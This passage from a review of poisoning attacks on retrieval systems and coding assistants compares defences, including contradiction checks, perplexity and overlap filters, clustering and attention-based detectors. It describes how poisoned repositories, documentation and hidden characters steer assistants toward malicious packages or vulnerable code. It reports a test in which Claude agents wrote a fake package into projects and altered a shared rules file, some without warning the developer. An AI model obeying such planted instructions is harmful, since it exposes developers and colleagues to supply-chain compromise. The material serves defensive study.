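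It is also unclear how much of each function the attacker changed. Gadey and colleagues used CodeBLEU, a measure of code similarity, to compare Qwen's output with the poisoned functions (0.59) and with the secure functions they came from (0.17). If each poisoned function had differed from its original by one call, as in the log-file example, the two scores should have been close. Many of the 85 functions are probably closer to new functions than to light edits.

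### Changes that a reviewer would approve

A careful reviewer could find the flaws in these examples, but would find none in the edits used in XOXO, another attack on coding assistants. The attacker changes code in the repository without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, so its tests still pass. But when the edited code is in the assistant's context, its new wording can lead the assistant to write flawed code elsewhere.

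In RAG-Pull, as Gadey and colleagues summarise it, the attacker inserts invisible characters into a public code repository or into the request itself, which steers the retriever towards malicious code. The attacker doesn't need to know how the retriever works. The text looks unchanged on screen, but software that searches for such characters can find them.

### Documentation that recommends a package

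An attacker can also get the assistant to write a function that has no flaws itself but loads harmful code from elsewhere. Programs routinely import packages, which are software that other people have published in a registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Installing a package can run its code with all the permissions of the developer who installs it, so the attacker only has to get the name of one malicious package into the project.

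Gadey and colleagues describe ImportSnare as poisoning the library documentation that an assistant retrieves, so that the generated code imports a package the attacker controls. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through software the victim depends on. A scan of the generated function for weaknesses such as SQL injection might find nothing wrong, because the harmful code is in the package.

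Context Hub, launched in March 2026, is a shared source of this kind of documentation. Andrew Ng, founder of the training company DeepLearning.AI, explains in *crowdsourced context for coding agents* that he often wrote documentation for his own coding agent. He and a collaborator built Context Hub over a weekend so that other developers wouldn't each have to do the same. Contributors submit pages as pull requests (proposed changes) on GitHub, maintainers merge them, and agents fetch them by name. Agents can also add to a page by leaving notes for other agents.

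Later that month, Mickey Shmueli tested whether a poisoned page in Context Hub could compromise a project. He develops LAP, a rival tool, so he had a reason to want a bad result for Context Hub. He discloses his work on LAP in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, and InfoWorld's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester* also reports it. But he published the counts for every condition, and a script checked the files for exact strings, which left little room for judgement.

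Shmueli wrote two poisoned guides, one for connecting bank accounts through Plaid and one for taking payments through Stripe. Both included a nonexistent package in the installation commands, import lines and code examples. They also contained an instruction to add a rule to the project's CLAUDE.md file requiring the package. The Stripe guide justified that rule as compliance with the payment card industry's security standard. Shmueli served the guides from a local copy of Context Hub and never submitted them to the live registry.

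He then had Claude Code set up Plaid or Stripe in a Python project. He used three Anthropic models, Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large), each at four levels of reasoning effort. He ran each combination of service, model and effort level ten times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run took place in an isolated container, with the project folder reset each time.

| Result, out of 40 runs | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
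|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: wrote the fake package into the project | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Stripe: wrote the fake package into the project | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Plaid: altered the rules file | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Stripe: altered the rules file | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Plaid: warned the developer | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Stripe: warned the developer | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku wrote the fake package into the project in all 80 of its runs and never warned about it. Sonnet wrote it in 35 of 80 runs and Opus in none. Sonnet warned about the package in 38 runs but added it anyway in some of them, so a developer who skimmed the reply could have missed the warning and kept the package.

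Opus altered the rules file in 15 of its 40 Stripe runs, listing the package as a requirement even though it had not installed the package itself. It gave a warning in nine of the 40 runs, so at least six of the alterations came without one. Developers usually share the rules file with the rest of the project, so a colleague's assistant would then read that the project requires the package. LAP lists this spread to other developers as proven, but the test showed only that agents alter the file. LAP reports no later session in which another agent obeyed the new rule.

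More reasoning effort seems to have helped Sonnet, which wrote the package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. It did not help Opus with the Stripe rules file, which Opus altered in 5 of 20 runs at the lower levels and 10 of 20 at the higher ones. With so few runs, the difference for Opus could easily be chance.

The instructions in the test made the attack easier. Shmueli used the system prompt to instruct the agent to look up documentation before writing any code and to follow the setup steps it found there. Developers do have to tell their agents to use Context Hub, and Ng suggests doing so in the prompt, but instructing an agent to follow the setup steps goes further. The success rates therefore apply to agents explicitly told to follow the documentation. An agent without that instruction might have ignored the package more often.

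The damage was also hypothetical, because the package didn't exist and installing it would have failed. A real attacker would first publish a package under that name, then wait for a developer to install the project's dependencies, a routine step. Anthropic has released newer models since March 2026, and LAP names the tested ones only by family, so the results are weak evidence about current versions.

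The test did not cover whether a maintainer would accept the poisoned page. Shmueli's evidence about that step is indirect. He found three security-related pull requests that nobody had reviewed, while documentation was merged within hours and some core team members merged their own changes almost immediately. When he audited the project on 20–23 March, nobody had publicly acknowledged a vulnerability report from 12 March. Contributors could also label their own pages as official. SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, drawing on a report in The Register, says he found no evidence of automated scanning but couldn't "say for certain what happens internally". Quick merges don't prove that a maintainer would miss a fake package in a Stripe guide, but a maintainer who doesn't know Stripe's package names well might. A registry with more than 1,000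 pages covers more libraries than a few reviewers can know.

A month earlier, in February 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed ContextCrush, a similar flaw in another documentation service, Context7. The service let library maintainers attach instructions for AI assistants to their documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, it delivered these instructions to agents exactly as submitted. Upstash, which runs Context7, published a fix on 23 February.

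### New content or weaker advice

Most of these attacks inject new content. ImportSnare and the Context Hub guides introduce a package, and ContextCrush introduced instructions. XOXO and RAG-Pull can alter existing text, but they don't make its advice less strict.

The poisoned functions used by Lin and colleagues and by Gadey and colleagues come closest to weakened guidance. Many of them look like what an attacker would produce by deleting a check from a genuine function. However, both teams added these functions as new entries and left the secure versions in the collection.

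Replacing the secure version of a function would probably do more damage than adding a vulnerable version alongside it. In Lin and colleagues' test, the vulnerable function competed with the fixed one, and JINA retrieved it for 38% of requests, which added 19 points to the share of CodeLlama's output that was vulnerable. If the attacker had edited the fixed function instead, there would have been no secure version to compete with, and JINA should have retrieved the altered one about as often as it ranked the right function first, which was 79% of the time. If each retrieved example had the same effect as in the test, the vulnerable share would rise from 29% to nearly 70%. This is a rough extrapolation, and it assumes the attacker has write access to a function that someone else maintains.

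It also applies only to code. A model that copies an example with a missing check leaves out the check too. With a written rule such as "consider Argon2id", the model still has to choose a function and write the call.

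## How contradiction checks work and what they catch

A contradiction check flags a passage when it conflicts with itself, with other passages or with the model's answer. It needs no list of true facts, so an operator can run it on an unverified corpus. But it can detect poisoned text only when there is something for that text to contradict.

### Premise, hypothesis and three probabilities

Most of these checks rely on natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns separate probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The three probabilities add up to 1. *LegalWiz* (2025) defines two statements as contradictory when they cannot both be true under the same interpretation.

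The premise "Store passwords with Argon2id and at least 19 MiB of memory" entails "Store passwords with Argon2id", contradicts "Never use Argon2id for passwords" and is neutral towards "Log users out after an hour." For the contradiction, a good model might return 0.01 for entailment, 0.02 for neutral and 0.97 for contradiction. Swapping the texts can change the label. If "Store passwords with Argon2id" is the premise and the full rule is the hypothesis, the right label is neutral, because the short sentence doesn't specify the amount of memory.

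The software reports a conflict when the contradiction probability passes a threshold. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 0.5. Its NLI model labels about 91% of pairs correctly on MNLI, a standard test of ordinary sentence pairs, but only 70% on ANLI, which uses deliberately hard ones. An attacker who knows about the check can write text that is more like the ANLI pairs.

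### Three places to look for a conflict

The software can check a single document for contradictions by splitting the text in two and using the first half as the premise and the second as the hypothesis. This suits attacks that keep the genuine rule and add a statement that contradicts it. The check takes one NLI run per document, but it doesn't compare conflicting sentences that fall in the same half.

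The software checks for contradictions between retrieved documents by comparing passages in pairs. Five passages make 10 pairs and 20 make 190. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) consider 190 too many for a system that has to answer quickly in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*. They also describe conflicts among three documents that pairwise comparison would miss. Suppose a family spends every winter holiday in the tropics according to one document, skis every winter according to another, and takes at most one holiday a year according to a third. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three can't be true.

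When a contradiction check compares the documents with the answer, each retrieved document is the premise and the model's answer is the hypothesis. This check can only run once the model has written something. Like RAGAS and ARES, it gives a good score to an answer that faithfully repeats a poisoned passage.

Shen and colleagues vary the comparison between documents by first having the language model answer the question from each document separately. The software discards every "I don't know", and the NLI model compares the remaining answers in pairs. Short answers to the same question are easier to compare than passages that may cover different subjects, but this method needs an extra call to the language model for every document.

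### How the Evaluation Agent reaches a verdict

The Evaluation Agent, a detector that Giri and colleagues built at Tampere University, checks all three places. It summarizes its findings as scores between 0 and 1 for factuality (F), consistency (C) and poison probability (P).

The agent calculates the factuality score, F, by comparing the documents with the answer. It combines the entailment probabilities of the documents that show meaningful entailment, and sets F to 0.5 if none does. It ignores contradiction probabilities because the NLI model, bart-large-mnli, gave values of about 0.99 to both contradictory and unrelated text, so counting them would have penalised harmless passages about other subjects. An answer that the documents contradict can therefore get the same 0.5 as one they never discuss.

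Consistency estimates how far the retrieved documents agree. The poison probability of each document draws on five signals:

| Signal | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|
| Linguistic patterns | Phrases that override earlier text or announce a contradiction |
| Structural anomalies | Too many capitals, suspicious repetition |
| Consistency within the document | A conflict between its two halves, found by NLI |
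| Consistency across documents | A conflict with another retrieved document, found by NLI |
| Semantic outliers | An embedding far from the average of the retrieved set |

Only two of the five are contradiction checks. Both could also give wrong results when comparing unrelated text, since the two halves of a long page often cover different subjects.

The agent then averages the documents' poison probabilities, giving more weight to the more relevant ones:

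P = Σ wᵢPᵢ, where wᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

Here Pᵢ is the poison probability of document i and sᵢ is its similarity to the question. If the best-matching passage has a similarity of 0.9 and the other four have 0.4 each, its weight is 0.9/2.5 = 0.36 and the others get 0.16 each. A suspicious passage that barely matches the question therefore has little influence.

The Trust Index combines the three numbers:

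T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

The agent flags the response if T falls below 0.5. Giri and colleagues chose the weights by hand and gave the poison signals the smallest weight because they considered those signals the least reliable. Shifting each weight by up to 0.10, in 125 combinations, never improved on the original choice.

With these weights, P can lower T by at most 0.25. That causes trouble when the model ignores a poisoned passage and answers from the good ones, because F and C stay high. With F at 0.8, C at 0.7 and P at 0.9, for instance, T is 0.32 + 0.245 + 0.025 = 0.59, and the response passes even though the agent is nearly certain of poison. Giri and colleagues therefore multiply T by a dampener whenever P exceeds 0.70:

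d(P) = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70) / 0.30

At P = 0.9 the dampener is 0.733, which lowers T from 0.59 to 0.43, below the threshold. The answer in this example may well be correct, and the flag is a warning about the passages it is based on.

Even with the dampener, a response with P at 0.9 ends up at 0.57 and passes if F and C are both 1. The formulas guarantee a flag only when P is above about 0.96.

### Results on TruthfulQA

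TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Giri and colleagues turned each question and its best answer into a document of 20 to 30 words. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write the responses. Each run contained 15 poisoned samples and 85 clean ones. In the "mixed" run, the four kinds of edit were assigned at random.

| Kind of edit | Caught, out of 15 | Recall (95% interval) | False alarms, out of 85 | Mean trust gap, clean minus poisoned |
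|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | 15 | 100% (80–100%) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Appended contradiction | 8 | 53% (30–75%) | 1 | 0.31 |
| Subtle manipulation | 3 | 20% (7–45%) | 0 | 0.15 |
| Entity swap | 0 | 0% (0–20%) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mixed | 6 | 40% (20–64%) | 0 | 0.23 |

The intervals are wide, but the order makes sense. Injected instructions contain phrases from the agent's pattern list and also clash with the rest of the document. An appended contradiction clashes too, although splitting a 30-word text in the middle may not separate the two statements cleanly. An entity swap replaces the true version with the false one, so comparing the two halves reveals no contradiction.

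The poison probabilities follow the same order. Samples with injected instructions averaged about 0.99, while entity swaps averaged 0.32, far below the level that activates the dampener. But the 0.99 is hard to reconcile with the published weighting. In the example above, one passage scored as certainly poisoned among four clean ones would give P = 0.36. Even if 30% of the neighbours were also poisoned, as in the whole corpus, the average would be about 0.55. Either the clean passages in those samples also scored close to 1, or the software combined the scores differently.

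Repeating the mixed run five times gave a recall of 40% every time. The runs used a fixed random seed to choose the questions and the documents to poison, so only the wording of the model's answers varied. Small changes in wording therefore hardly affected recall, but a fresh set of 15 poisoned documents could still give a quite different result.

Giri and colleagues also recalculated the mixed run with parts of the score left out:

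| What the verdict uses | Caught, out of 15 | False alarms, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 1 |
| F and C | 2 | 3 |
| Full Trust Index, no dampener | 2 | 0 |
| Full Trust Index with dampener | 6 | 0 |
| P only | 8 | 2 |

Comparing the documents with the answer caught no attacks by itself, as expected, because an answer scores well when it faithfully repeats the documents. The poison detector alone caught two more attacks than the complete agent but raised two false alarms. Giri and colleagues fairly describe the full index as trading recall for precision, although the trade involves only those four cases.

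The recalculation doesn't separate the five poison signals, so it doesn't show how much of the success against injected instructions came from NLI and how much from the list of phrases. The split matters because the same team wrote both the list and the attacks, and an attacker can choose other words.

### Answer style, FEVER and running time

The agent's verdict also depends on how the answering model writes. Qwen 3.5 35B tends to hedge and to open with phrases such as "Based on the provided context", which lowers the entailment score even when the answer is right. Clean samples averaged a trust score of about 0.64 with Qwen and 0.83 with Llama. With Qwen, the agent raised 21 to 23 false alarms on 85 clean samples, and its accuracy fell to 71%, below the 85% it would have scored by never raising an alarm. Accuracy was 87% with Mistral 7B, which is a fifth of Qwen's size, so model size was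 evidently not the cause.

Giri and colleagues tried to correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each model, at a level that about 10% of clean samples would fail. The thresholds were 0.71 for Llama, 0.58 for Mistral and 0.43 for Qwen. On new samples, Qwen's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 74.5%, but Mistral's fell from 79.3% to 74.1%. The percentages they report imply that about 26% of these samples were poisoned, so never raising an alarm would have been about 74% accurate. After calibration, the agent did no better than that with either Qwen or Mistral. With Llama, it found more of the poisoned samples, as recall rose from 41% to 58%, but precision fell from 96% to 72%.

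The trust scores somewhat distinguish clean samples from poisoned ones, whatever the threshold. In a random pair of one clean and one poisoned sample, the clean one has the higher trust score 81% of the time with Llama, 79% with Mistral and 73% with Qwen, compared with 50% by chance.

On FEVER, a collection of factual claims with verdicts, even that signal was nearly absent. The claims were only 8 to 12 words long, so about 70% of the factuality scores fell back to 0.5. Giri and colleagues lengthened the documents to 30 or 40 words by adding a question and the verdict, but accuracy was still only 73%, and the average trust scores of clean and poisoned samples differed by just 0.035. They conclude that each new dataset needs its own calibration. But moving a threshold can't separate scores that overlap this much, so FEVER probably needs better signals as well.

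The agent added about 15 seconds per query, mostly for up to 20 NLI runs on an ordinary processor. Five documents would account for 20 runs if the agent compares each document with the answer (5 runs), the two halves of each document with each other (5) and every pair of documents (10). Giri and colleagues expect a graphics processor to bring the added time below 2 seconds. They say this time grows in proportion to the number of documents, but the number of pairs grows faster. If the agent compares every pair, 20 documents would need 230 runs. With three documents instead of five, the agent added roughly half as much time and caught the same share of poisoned content.

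### Language models as conflict detectors

A general language model is the obvious replacement for a small NLI model because it can process longer texts and follow multi-step reasoning. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest it often does better, particularly when the comparison is narrow.

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a small embedding-based classifier on 5,000 document pairs. GPT-4o-mini classified 95.1% of the pairs correctly, and the small classifier 89.2%. Most pairs contained no conflict, so both figures overstate how well the methods detect conflicts. Running GPT-4o-mini on every pair cost about 7 cents per question. A combined system that used it only when the classifier's confidence was low cost under 3 cents, but its accuracy was 90.8%, barely better than the classifier alone.

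Wang and colleagues also tested an NLI filter, but measured only the accuracy of the final answers. On three question sets, the system answered correctly 55% to 62% of the time when an NLI model removed conflicting passages, and 61% to 65% of the time when GPT-4o-mini looked for conflicts and wrote the answer in a single step. Part of that difference may come from how the two methods handled the conflicts they found.

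Gokul and colleagues gave models a whole set of retrieved documents at once and asked whether the set contained any conflict. Claude 3 Sonnet, told to reason step by step, did best. When it reported a conflict, it was right 95% of the time, but it found only 57% of the conflicts. Step-by-step reasoning helped the Claude models but made Llama 3.3 70B much worse, reducing its recall from 54% to 20%.

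The best detection rate was 89% for two documents that contradicted each other, but only 46% for a single document that contradicted itself. Appending a contradiction to a document creates the second kind of conflict. The 46% rate is no better than the 8 out of 15 that the Evaluation Agent caught, though the tests are too different to compare directly. Models also found conflicts more easily when they concerned the most important statement in a document, so tampering with a side condition is harder to detect.

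*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) tested whether models could find contradictions between two texts. It used 1,080 pairs built from a database of linked facts, and many of the conflicts were apparent only after combining two or three statements. Mixtral 8x7B detected 38% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini 84%. A conflict counted as detected only if the model found it in all three attempts. No model identified every place where the texts conflicted in more than 55% of the pairs. The detection rates call for some caution because every pair contained a conflict, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100%.

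These models are now old. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result, using Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model received one claim and one document at a time, and labelled the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A conflict exists when at least one document supports the claim and another contradicts it. On 2,293 cases, precision was 98% and recall 90%. The "irrelevant" label also deals with the problem that led Giri and colleagues to ignore contradictions.

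Performance may be slightly better than that, because 28 of the 50 errors Liu and colleagues inspected were mistakes in the test's own labels. Of the other 22, 11 involved a document that contradicted itself, so this remained a weak point. The newer model and the narrower question probably both contributed to the high recall. Liu and colleagues note that showing the model all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because the model misses or merges conflicting details.

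Many of the conflicts in that test were obvious, such as a false author for a famous book or a wrong founding year for a university. Contradictions are much harder to find in long documents written for real use. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), two language models searched ten privacy policies for contradictions. Only 18 of the 120 they reported were real, and the best combination of model and prompt was right 26% of the time. The specialised tools in the same test found no real contradictions.

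The system in *Policy Central* (2026), which searches a police department's policies, found 16 of 26 known conflicts. Its developers consider this figure optimistic because they had used the same 26 conflicts while building the system. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models including GPT-5 missed most of the contradictions that a human reader had found in full research papers. But GPT-5 found five that the reader had missed, so a model and a person may be more useful together than either alone.

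### Which side of a conflict is false

Even a perfect detector would establish only that two texts disagree, and legitimate documents often do. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) examines medical questions for which the retriever fetches research abstracts from different years, and finds that contradictions between the abstracts make answers less accurate. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 25% of unambiguous questions retrieved contradictory evidence. If one question in four raises an alarm, few operators will investigate each one as a possible attack.

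Choosing which of two contradicting documents to trust is a separate task with its own errors. Wang and colleagues score each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the others. On 200 factual conflicts, this method matched human judges' choice of the correct source 83% of the time, compared with 53% for a random choice.

Authority and recency mattered most in these scores. A language model extracts the scores, and it may have little evidence besides the text, which an attacker can write to sound official and new. When a conflict appears to be about timing, the system ranks the documents by date and favours the latest. That rule would probably help CorruptRAG, the attack by Zhang and colleagues that presents the true answer as outdated.

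A model that detects a conflict may still be misled by the poisoned content. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), telling a model to check for contradictions reduced the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%. A later section discusses this problem.

### Majorities and sole sources

Many systems resolve conflicts between documents by keeping the majority view. Shen and colleagues do this with a graph in which each document is a point and each conflict is a line between two points. The software keeps the largest group of documents with no lines between them, and breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. If the retriever returns three genuine documents that agree and two planted ones that conflict with them, the software keeps the genuine three. But if three of the five are planted and agree with each other, it keeps those instead.

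With an NLI model that never errs, this method removes all planted documents as long as they make up less than half of the set. For a model that sometimes errs, Shen and colleagues prove that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the model's errors are rare enough, the chance that a planted document survives shrinks towards zero as the set grows. With eight genuine documents, for example, the model can wrongly flag conflicts in at most about 6% of the pairs of genuine documents, and this limit falls as the number of genuine documents rises. PoisonedRAG is far outside these conditions because its planted texts took most or all of the retrieved places.

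*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system that gives a document a higher trust score if its words resemble those of the whole retrieved set. When planted texts made up 80% of that set, the document with the highest score was malicious on 63% of questions from HotpotQA, 32% from Natural Questions and 12% from MS-MARCO. Real attacks would probably do better, because the planted documents in this test carried a label identifying them as poisoned, which the system used to lower their scores.

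A misleading majority can also arise without an attacker. Liu and colleagues fed detected conflicts back to a model and had it answer again, which usually helped. But when asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal, then changed its answer because most of the retrieved pages described chewing it as illegal too.

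One remedy is to judge each document separately, so that repeating a claim adds no weight to it. *TRIS* (2026) does this with a language model that compares each document with what the model learned in training. If the model isn't confident, the system keeps the document. This protects genuine news, but a false claim about a recent change in password rules would also have a good chance of staying.

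When only one document covers a subject, there is no majority. An operator can look for conflicts beyond the few passages that a question retrieves, as *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes for all of Wikipedia. That helps if another document states the same fact, but a company's internal rule may be written down only once.

Suppose an attacker edits that one passage, and the model repeats the altered rule. The Evaluation Agent would find that the answer follows from the document, that no other passage disagrees, and that the text contains no suspicious phrases. If F and C are both 0.9 and P is 0.32 (the average for entity swaps), T would be about 0.85, slightly above the average of about 0.83 for clean samples in the TruthfulQA test.

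## Detection from text statistics and from the model's internal signals

Some detectors find poisoned text by measuring properties that an attacker's methods tend to produce in it, or by recording what happens inside the language model as it processes the passages. Neither approach needs a contradiction. Researchers tested nearly all of these detectors on PoisonedRAG texts, so the results mainly show how well each signal detects that attack.

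### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after those before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Attacks that swap tokens one at a time to raise a similarity score can produce strings that nobody would write, and these have a high perplexity.

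PoisonedRAG texts are ordinary prose written by GPT-4. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that always removes the passage with the highest perplexity. They planted one poisoned text among ten passages from Google Search and asked Mistral-7B multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a dataset about current events. The last column shows results for their own method, the AV Filter, which uses attention and is discussed below.

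| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, perplexity filter | ASR, AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | 31% | 18% | 7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 30% | 32% | 8% |
| RAG Paradox | 41% | 55% | 3% |

The perplexity filter helped against planted instructions but not against PoisonedRAG. RAG Paradox succeeded more often with the filter than without it, presumably because the filter usually removed a genuine passage. On two other question sets, the filter changed RAG Paradox's success rate by only about three points, raising it on one and lowering it on the other. Confundo should also be hard to detect by perplexity, since Hu and colleagues rewarded fluent drafts when training it.

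For coding assistants, a strict threshold would probably remove useful documentation, because a language model can also assign low probability to genuine configuration files and error messages.

### Unusual overlap with the question

A planted text has to match the question and also lead to the false answer, so it often packs the words of both into a small space. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this in a filter called FilterRAG. A small language model first answers the question from each retrieved text separately. The software then counts how often words from the question or from that answer occur in the text, including words of similar meaning, and divides by the number of different words in the text:

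Freq-Density = (occurrences of matching words) / (number of different words)

FilterRAG removes any text that scores 0.2 or more. In the test, the retriever returned two planted and two clean texts, and the filter selected two for the prompt. With GPT-4 answering, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 9% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9% on MS-MARCO and from 87% to 3% on Natural Questions. These rates are close to those without any poison (9%, 5% and 2%), which aren't zero because a model sometimes gives the attacker's answer even without planted texts.

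The filter is sensitive to its threshold. On MS-MARCO, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced the share of correct answers from 84% to 62% because the filter removed many genuine texts. Raising it to 0.3 increased the share of places in the prompt filled by planted texts from 6.5% to 23%.

A genuine coding rule could easily fail this test. In the question-and-answer form that Giri and colleagues used, the password rule reads, "How should passwords be stored? Use Argon2id with at least 19 MiB of memory, two iterations and a parallelism of 1." This text contains 20 different words. If a developer asks exactly that question and the small model answers "Argon2id", six words match, so the score is 6/20 = 0.30 and FilterRAG would remove the rule. Edemacu and colleagues note that clean and planted texts differ less when passages are short, as most entries on a page of frequently asked questions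 are.

An attacker can lower the score by using synonyms or surrounding the claim with other material. When the filter counted only exact word matches, planted texts filled 41.5% of the places in the prompt. Matching by meaning catches much of what exact matching misses, but the test didn't include attackers who knew about the filter. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, feeds Freq-Density, perplexity and two other measures to a trained classifier. It usually kept a few more correct answers, but Edemacu and colleagues also trained it on PoisonedRAG texts.

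### Groups of near-identical passages

An attacker who plants five texts for one question usually generates all five from the same prompt, so their vectors lie close together. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for such groups with K-means clustering. It picks two centres, assigns each retrieved passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its passages, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It then measures word overlap within each group with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and removes any group whose members are too alike.

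The overlap check is meant to avoid deleting a genuine passage that happens to be grouped with a single planted one. Zhou and colleagues therefore don't expect this stage to stop a single text, and it mostly doesn't. With one PoisonedRAG text per question and Mistral Nemo 12B, clustering changed the attack success rate from 68% to 54% on HotpotQA, from 51% to 40% on Natural Questions and from 43% to 44% on MS-MARCO. A second stage brought the rates down to 11–13%. In that stage, the model generates information about the question from memory and compares it with the documents, which amounts to checking whether the documents contradict the model's memory.

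RAGDefender, the system in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), uses TF-IDF to find its groups with less computation. TF-IDF gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one passage but rare in the others. RAGDefender clusters passages for questions about a single fact. For questions that combine several facts, where genuine passages differ from one another, it looks for passages that lie close together. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes clustering the whole corpus before retrieval and excluding documents that are too close to the centre of their cluster.

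Each of these filters relies on genuine documents being more varied than planted ones. That is doubtful for security advice, because many programming guides copy OWASP's figures and sometimes its sentences. If the retriever returned four copies of the genuine rule and one planted text that contradicted it, a clustering filter could remove the genuine copies.

### Uncertainty in the output

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Bites* that Llama-3.1-8B became more confident when its documents were poisoned. The model gave the words of its answers a higher average probability, and ten sampled answers to the same question were more alike. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore miss many attacks.

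A detector can avoid choosing a direction by looking for any departure from normal output. Levi (2026) tried this in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, without training on examples of poison. For each of 100 HotpotQA questions, the model summarises up to ten combinations of five clean documents. The detector records each summary's embedding, the model's activations (explained below), and TokenSAR, an uncertainty score that gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning. Levi then replaces one to three of the documents with poisoned ones and applies Grubbs' test, a standard outlier test, to the new summary.

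The detector flagged 2,010 of 2,496 poisoned combinations, or 80.5%. It did as well with a request for a summary as with the attacker's target question, which would let an operator screen documents before anyone asks about them. TokenSAR alone flagged all 2,010, so the other two scores did not raise the detection rate.

Levi did not measure false alarms and describes the study as preliminary. Without that figure, the 80.5% is weak evidence that the detector works, since one that also flagged four in five clean summaries would look just as good. The embedding and activation scores are particularly likely to raise false alarms because they measure distance from the average of the ten clean summaries. Those ten are included in the average, so an eleventh clean summary would typically lie about 10% farther from it than they do. The counts also need checking because TokenSAR and the activations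 flagged exactly the same number of cases with both prompts, which is surprising when the model wrote different texts.

### Attention on one document

As a language model writes each token, it calculates attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. If one planted passage has to outweigh nine genuine ones, the model should give it an unusually large share of the attention. The AV Filter measures that share by averaging the weights over all parts of the model, adding up the attention from the answer to each passage, and converting the totals to percentages. If the variance of these percentages is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest share. It repeats this until the variance falls below the threshold or it has removed as many passages as the operator thinks an attacker could have planted, which was one in ten in the main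 tests.

Here is how the numbers behave with five documents:

| | Share of attention, documents 1 to 5 | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 22%, 19%, 21%, 18%, 20% | 2 | 1.61 |
| Concentrated | 60%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 400 | 1.23 |

The AV Filter's threshold comes from sets of ten passages, so it doesn't transfer exactly to five, but 2 and 400 are far apart. D-SCAN, the detector described next, measures spread with entropy, −Σ w ln w, where w is each document's share as a fraction. For five documents, entropy is highest when all shares are equal, at ln 5, or 1.61.

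Neither number depends on whether document 1 is true. If a developer asks about a rule that only one of the five documents covers, the model should rely on that document, which could produce the second row without any attack. Choudhary and colleagues found that the AV Filter removed at least one passage from 24% of clean sets on average, with rates of about 10% on the multiple-choice questions and 36% on Natural Questions. They accept this because losing one genuine passage rarely matters when others repeat the answer, and they explicitly assume that at least two passages contain the answer. If only one does, the filter could delete it and leave the model to answer from the rest.

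Where that assumption held well enough, the filter removed the planted text in 86% of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence, and it lowered accuracy on clean questions by 4 to 6 percentage points. The PoisonedRAG passages in this test were twice as long as the genuine ones, because Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false text in each, and longer passages receive more attention. But length doesn't explain most of the result, because the filter still removed 74% of the PoisonedRAG texts when it counted only the five most attended tokens in each passage, compared with 81% when it counted every token. The filter did worse against CorruptRAG on Llama 2, where the attack success rate on RealtimeQA's open questions fell only from 63% to 39%.

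Choudhary and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks on their own filter, which succeeded on 22% of questions on average and 35% (7 of 20) at most. The increase over the ordinary attack is hard to judge because they preferred questions on which that attack had already worked. In the table at the start of this section, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 30% to 8%, so even without adaptation, over a quarter as many attacks succeeded with the filter as without it. The adaptive attacks succeeded on 20% and 25% of questions from the same set. Each adaptive text took up to five hours of computing and was tailored to a single question, and the gain may be very small.

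### D-SCAN and failed attacks

D-SCAN, from Ren and colleagues, replaces the fixed threshold with a trained classifier. The model first answers the question from five documents, ten times over. For each document Dₖ, the software adds up the attention from every token of the answer (t) to every token of the document (j) and divides by the document's length Lₖ, so that long documents have no advantage:

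A(Dₖ) = (1/Lₖ) Σₜ Σⱼ αₜⱼ

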